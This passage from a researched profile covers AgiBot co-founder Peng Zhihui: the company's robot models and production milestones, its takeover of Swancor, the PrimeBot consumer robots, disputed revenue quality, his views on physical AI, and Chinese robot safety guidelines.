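GO-1 learned from recordings people had made beforehand. AgiBot's research page now describes a system that updates models across a fleet of robots while they work, with large improvements within hours. If one robot finds a better way to grip a slippery bottle, the others can benefit without an operator recording new demonstrations. The page also lists a "world model", which AgiBot introduced in August 2025 as Genie Envisioner. It predicts how a scene will change, so a robot can try out a movement in simulation first.

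AgiBot has also widened its aims beyond handling objects, which was all GO-1 dealt with. By April 2026 it was dividing its AI into three parts, for moving the body, interacting with people and doing physical work. datayuan reports six new AI models and four new robots at that month's conference, and AGIBOT's own announcement also gives four robots. eWeek's *China’s AGIBOT Launches ‘Deployment Year One’ with 5 Robots, 8 AI Models* (2026) gives higher figures for both, possibly because it counted variants separately.

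The data may stay in use longer than the model. AgiBot has published a 2026 successor to the original collection, and *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), a paper on a newer robot model, cites both collections. The original collection's licence lets anyone use and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes, so a university can build on it, but a rival manufacturer can't put it into a product without further permission.

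### Production and funding to mid-2025

In August 2024 Jiang Qingsong, then an AgiBot executive, said that the company would start deliveries in October and ship 300 robots by the end of the year. AgiBot later said that it had made 962 by 15 December, and the 1,000th followed in January 2025. By then the company was less than two years old and had moved well beyond prototypes. The production figures don't show how many robots it delivered, since a finished robot had not necessarily gone to a customer. About 100 of AgiBot's robots were used in the data-collection building alone.

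AgiBot raised money four times in roughly its first six months, and the carmaker BYD took a 3.76 per cent stake in the summer of 2023. In March 2025 the internet company Tencent led a new round, with the electronics maker TCL's fund and the motor manufacturer Wolong among the other investors. Zhang (2025) puts Tencent's stake at 2.06 per cent in *Former Huawei "Genius Youth" Secures Tencent-Backed Funding for Agibot Robotics*, another headline that credits Peng.

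Zhang reported, citing industry insiders, that AgiBot was discussing a further round at a valuation of 15 billion yuan, about US$2.07 billion. Many accounts attach that valuation to the Tencent round, but Zhang's report leaves open what Tencent paid. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Launches Hong Kong IPO Process* (2026) later gave 15 billion yuan as a valuation disclosed in 2025, without linking it to a particular investor. At that valuation, Tencent's stake would have been worth about 309 million yuan.

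## Company chairman and robot advocate, since July 2025

On 8 July 2025, AgiBot and its senior staff agreed to buy control of Swancor, a listed company that makes materials for wind-turbine blades and other composites. As a result, Peng became Swancor's chairman, though legal control went to Deng Taihua.

### How AgiBot bought Swancor

Two partnerships set up by AgiBot and its core team bought the shares in Swancor. According to their filing, *上纬新材料科技股份有限公司详式权益变动报告书* (2025), the main partnership agreed to buy 24.99 per cent of Swancor from its parent, and the smaller one 5 per cent from the parent and another shareholder. Both paid 7.78 yuan a share.

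That gave them 29.99 per cent, just under the 30 per cent at which Chinese rules generally require a buyer to bid for more. This was enough to control the company because the parent and a related company gave up the voting rights on their remaining shares, about 54 per cent of the total.

The second step was a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares from any holder at a fixed price. Swancor's notice, *关于收到要约收购报告书摘要的提示性公告* (2025), gives the same price and a limit of 37 per cent. The parent had already promised to sell 33.63 per cent.

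| Source of the shares | Share of Swancor |
|---|---|
| Transfer to the main partnership | 24.99% |
| Transfer to the smaller partnership | 5.00% |
| Parent's promised sale in the tender offer | 33.63% |
| Total | 63.62% |

林 and 王 report exactly this total, 63.62 per cent, as the final stake, so almost nobody else can have accepted the offer, probably because the market price had risen far above 7.78 yuan. They put the cost at about 2.1 billion yuan, but that is what the buyers would have paid if the offer had been fully taken up. At 7.78 yuan a share, the 63.62 per cent stake cost just under 2 billion. Qiao gives the main holding as 58.6 per cent and the combined voting rights as 63.6 per cent.

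In the filing, the buyers name Deng as Swancor's future "actual controller", the person who ultimately directs the controlling votes. He promised to keep that role for 36 months. Peng appears only in a note, as one of several executives who planned to invest through a partnership. Together they expected to supply at least half of the partnership's money, but the note gives no individual amounts.

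### Was it a back-door listing?

In a back-door listing, a private company avoids an ordinary flotation by taking over a listed company and moving its own business into it. 林 and 王 write that AgiBot has repeatedly denied doing this.

One clause in the purchase contract helps explain the suspicion. The buyers could refuse to complete the deal if they found anything that might stop Swancor from issuing shares to buy assets, carrying out a major restructuring or raising new capital within 36 months. Such a clause would help a company that planned to move its business into Swancor later, but it would also suit a buyer that only wanted to raise money for Swancor.

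The denial has held up so far. AgiBot has kept its industrial and commercial robots and is preparing its own listing in Hong Kong, while Swancor has started a separate consumer robot business. But the two companies share technology, suppliers and a famous chairman, and investors have treated Swancor as a robot stock.

Swancor's shares were trading at 118.31 yuan on 26 November 2025, up about 1,416 per cent since the announcement, according to Qiao. Yicai's *China's Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* (2026) reports that they closed at 216.02 yuan on 9 November 2026. That is nearly 28 times the price AgiBot's partnerships had paid. The sellers had owned about 85 per cent of the company before the deal, so outside investors were competing for few shares, which probably made the rise steeper.

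### Peng's offices and honours

Swancor announced on 25 November 2025 that Peng had become chairman. Its nine-member board also includes two other AgiBot executives, Jiang Qingsong and Niu Jia. The buyers' filing also lists Swancor's chief executive, Tian Hua, among AgiBot's core executives. Deng is not among the directors Qiao names.

Six months later, KrASIA's *Peng Zhihui named Swancor chairman* presented the appointment as new after the business register was updated to reflect the earlier election.

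In November 2026 Peng was still chairman of Swancor, and co-founder, president and chief technology officer of AgiBot. 每日经济新闻's *“稚晖君”任越影机器人公司法定代表人* (2026) reports that he is also a director and the legal representative of a new AgiBot subsidiary in Shenzhen, with registered capital of 4 million yuan. A legal representative is the person who acts for a Chinese company in law.

In April 2025 Peng attended a symposium on the economy chaired by Premier Li Qiang, according to 都市现场. Xinhua reports that he received the 2026 China Youth May Fourth Medal, a national honour for young people.

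He is also one of five deputy chairmen of a humanoid robot standards committee at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), according to an English copy of MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026). Another is Wang Xingxing, the founder of AgiBot's main rival, Unitree. TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee with members from Unitree, Zhiyuan, Xiaomi* (2025) reported a proposed list of 65 members that November. The ministry set up the committee on 26 December with 76 members, according to *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

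### A robot for the price of a phone

Swancor's robot brand, PrimeBot (启元), launched two small robots, the Q1 and T1, on 20 September 2026. Peng, as the company's "product experience officer", presented them. Prices start at 19,999 yuan, about half the 39,900 yuan that 林 and 王 give for Unitree's R1.

The Q1 is 88 cm tall, weighs 15 kg and folds into a backpack. Peng said the team visited dozens of homes and chose a height close to the eye level of a two- or three-year-old. Its small size also makes the engineering easier, because it needs roughly a seventh of the A1's joint torque. Each joint motor weighs 260 grams and can briefly produce about 22 newton-metres.

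Yicai reports that PrimeBot had made 10,000 of the two models by 8 November. In the first half of 2026, Swancor lost 167 million yuan after spending 164 million on robot research, though customers had paid 210 million in advance.

### AgiBot's growth

Peng and his colleagues have announced a new production milestone about every three months. The first three dates below come from 财闻要鉴's *马斯克傻眼！放弃华为200万年薪的“天才少年”，干到500亿干翻特斯拉机器人* (2026), a gushing self-published post, but reports in Xinhua and China Daily support the 2026 dates. The last date comes from Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026).

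| Robot | Date |
|---|---|
| 5,000th | 8 December 2025 |
| 10,000th | 30 March 2026 |
| 15,000th | 28 June 2026 |
| 20,000th | September 2026 |

In July, Peng pointed to a tripling in half a year, from 5,000 to 15,000, according to 证券时报's *智元携全系列产品、多个部署态场景参展WAIC*. He used it to support a forecast that the industry would make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. The article calls these figures capacity, but they match the running totals of robots built, which can only go up. Production sped up much less, from 5,000 robots in 16 weeks to 5,000 in about 13.

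China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. That target looks ambitious, because AgiBot made only about 15,000 in the first nine months. Even with PrimeBot's 10,000, it would need about 15,000 more in the final quarter to reach the lower figure.

On 29 October Peng announced revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. AgiBot had reported about 60 million yuan for 2024 and 1.05 billion for 2025, with a loss of 83.5 million that year. 林 and 王 write that revenue exceeded 1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it must have been slightly lower in the second. Unitree's revenue for the same half was 1.152 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网科技's *智元机器人2026年上半年营收接近20亿元，累计下线20000台* (2026).

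AgiBot is probably the largest humanoid maker by shipments. Xinhua puts its share of the world market at 39 per cent in 2025, without naming a source, and Gasgoo puts it at more than 43 per cent in 2026. The research firm SAG counted 44 per cent for the first half of 2026. 财闻要鉴 reports that this share represents 8,400 robots, compared with 5,900 for Unitree, and these figures are plausible given AgiBot's production. The rankings depend on whether researchers count two-armed robots on wheels as humanoids.

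### Who buys the robots

The strongest criticism concerns the quality of the sales. In September 2026 Shao Tianlan, founder of the robotics company Mech-Mind, accused a group of embodied AI companies of having false and unsustainable revenue from data-collection centres and deals with related companies. 林 and 王 quote him in an article about AgiBot but do not report that he named the company.

According to an industry insider, a robot company using this method helps set up a data centre, sells it robots and records the payment as revenue. It then buys back the data and records that cost as research spending. If it sold 10 million yuan of robots and bought 8 million of data, it would report 10 million in sales and 8 million in research spending, although only 2 million had come in from outside. The data may still be useful, but the sales would be weak evidence of demand.

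林 and 王 give one example of AgiBot selling to a related buyer. In July 2025 AgiBot won a 12.7 million yuan order from a Zhuhai company in which it held 30 per cent and one of its state-owned shareholders held 40 per cent. The order was only about 1.2 per cent of AgiBot's revenue that year, and 林 and 王 do not show that AgiBot bought the data back. Auditors will have to establish how much of AgiBot's revenue comes from such deals.

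Industry-wide figures also suggest that factories are not yet the main customers. An industry alliance counted 218 publicly disclosed Chinese orders for humanoid and embodied robots in the first half of 2026, worth 1.723 billion yuan. Schools and research institutes accounted for 55.5 per cent and industrial companies for 21.1 per cent, mostly for trials, showrooms and training. The count excludes private sales, so AgiBot's mix of customers may differ.

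AgiBot's planned Hong Kong listing will put these accounts under closer scrutiny. Chan (2026) reports that the company had hired Citic Securities, CICC and Morgan Stanley, and had been aiming for a valuation of HK$40 billion to HK$50 billion. Gasgoo's *Seeds* (2026) reports that by 2 December AgiBot had closed a funding round that valued it at more than 60 billion yuan, which could delay the listing under Hong Kong's rules.

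### How Peng expects robots to improve

Peng sees mass production as a way to improve AI as well as to make money. He told Xinhua that robots at work produce real-world data, and that this data improves the models, creating more uses and demand. He calls the business strategy 沿途下蛋, "laying eggs along the way". AgiBot sells robots for the jobs they can already do instead of waiting for a general robot brain, much as carmakers sold driver assistance before full self-driving.

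The argument depends on what the robots are doing. A machine that moves the same tray all day soon has little new to record, and one in a showroom may have even less. AgiBot also found in its own experiments with GO-1's training data that unchecked recordings could make a model worse. More robots will help most if they do varied work and the company can sort good data from bad.

Peng also thinks China has an advantage. He told Xinhua that other countries started earlier on theory, but China "wins on engineering, supply chains, and scenarios", meaning places to use the robots. AgiBot's costs support his point about manufacturing. Xinhua reports that the cost of a robot has fallen from over a million yuan to less than 200,000. But chips are a weak spot. Zhan Kun, who runs AgiBot's supply chain, told China Daily that securing them was a major challenge, and Peng has said the company does not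 yet design the main chips in its latest hardware.

He is more cautious about the AI. According to Gasgoo, he believes that going from "usable" to "general purpose" will take several technical leaps. He told 高 (2026), in *AI·具身会客厅｜对话智元联合创始人、总裁兼CTO彭志辉*, that AgiBot had passed the first of his five stages of physical AI, a usable body. He said it was moving from the second, skill in particular fields, towards the third, a sufficiently general model. He expects the robot industry's "ChatGPT moment" at that third stage.

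Peng told 高 that four problems remained:

- **Speed:** A very large model in a data centre may need more than ten minutes to reason through a simple task. He proposes dividing the work between layers of software and training smaller models to imitate the large one.
- **Reliability:** More general models are more likely to "hallucinate", and a robot cannot take back a wrong movement as easily as a chatbot can correct a sentence.
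- **Physical common sense:** Models trained mostly on digital material lack experience of gravity and friction. Simulated worlds may help.
- **Checking the result:** A robot has to see whether its action worked and respond if it did not.

Gao also asked why AgiBot should build its own models when general ones such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were moving into robotics. Peng argued that AgiBot would benefit either way. If general models learned to control robots well, he said, companies would compete on robot bodies, where AgiBot was strong. If they didn't, companies would need specialised models trained on data from real robots, which AgiBot had.

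The first half of that argument is less convincing. In the same interview, Peng warned that customers with their own models could easily replace a company that supplied only robot bodies. AgiBot could be in that position if another company owned the best model.

### Do the robots help workers or replace them?

Peng told Xinhua that robots "are meant to enhance human capability, not substitute it". He expects them to take over dull tasks, stay beside people and cooperate with them. In August 2026 he wrote that robots should extend human creativity and become as natural a part of life as phones, according to IT之家's *上纬新材董事长彭志辉* (2026). PrimeBot's small robots, which owners can program and customise, fit that description reasonably well.

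AgiBot's factory work fits it less well. On 14 April 2026 four of its robots completed a live-streamed eight-hour shift on an assembly line in Nanchang. They picked up parts, put them in test boxes and flagged defects at close to human speed. Xinhua does not report how many parts they handled or how often people stepped in, so the shift is better evidence of endurance than of productivity.

From 23 to 28 June, eight robots ran round the clock on a tablet line at Longcheer, a manufacturer in the same city. China Daily calls this "prototype validation", though it also reports that the robots sorted good products from bad without a mistake. Yao Maoqing of AgiBot said robots solve problems with recruitment and staff turnover, and have no moods or unplanned absences. 证券时报 notes that AgiBot's warehouse robots need no night shift.

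These robots substitute for people in certain tasks, but nobody need lose a job as a result. Factories may be filling posts that nobody wants, or moving staff to better work. Neither China Daily nor Xinhua reports what happened to the workers on these lines, which would be the best test of Peng's claim.

His new measure of robot work points the same way. On 29 October he introduced the "Worken", a blend of "work" and "token", the unit in which AI companies measure text. Its Chinese name, 智元, is also AgiBot's. The formula is:

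*Worken* = active robots × hours of autonomous work × output efficiency

As a hypothetical example, eight robots that each worked alone for 20 hours at an efficiency of 0.8 would score 128. Peng's sensible reason for using this measure is that a robot switched on for eight hours has not necessarily done eight hours of useful work. He told 高 that building 10,000 robots was only a manufacturing success, and that physical AI would succeed when all of them were doing real jobs.

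But the formula counts only what robots do by themselves. A robot that doubled a human worker's output would get no credit for the increase. The result also depends heavily on the efficiency figure, and neither 高 nor Gasgoo explains how AgiBot calculates it. The company is testing the measure at hotels, tourist sites and Longcheer's production lines.

Peng told Gao that mass deployment is limited mainly by whether customers will pay for a robot over its whole life, including maintenance and software updates, and not by production capacity. If every robot needs its own minder, deployment will not make financial sense.

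### Safety and regulation

Peng has said little about AI safety in his reported speeches and interviews. 证券时报 reports that he considers safety a key precondition for embodied AI, but gives no further detail. He discussed hallucination with 高 as a matter of reliability, and the harm he mentioned was a stopped production line. The coverage contains no statement from him on regulation, legal liability or the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

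Others in the field have been more specific. In a discussion at a conference in Wuzhen that November, Zhu Haifeng of the testing company TÜV SÜD pointed out that an emergency stop, standard on most machines, can make a humanoid fall over (胡, 2026, *机器人出事故谁担责？乌镇峰会聚焦具身智能安全*). Someone who runs up to press the button may be in more danger, and many humanoids have no such button.

On 30 November a national ethics committee published guidelines for research on intelligent robots. 刘 (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, reports that developers should make sure people can pause or stop a robot, and should not disguise it as a human. If a robot is aimed at children or designed for emotional interaction, developers must not try to increase users' attachment to it or the time they spend with it. This matters for PrimeBot, which sells its robots for companionship and education at home.

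杨 (2026) reports in China Electronics News that Peng's own standards committee also has a safety working group and is planning safety and ethics standards for robots from development to retirement. Yin Chengxin, a member of the committee's secretariat, described this work, but the article does not record what Peng has contributed.
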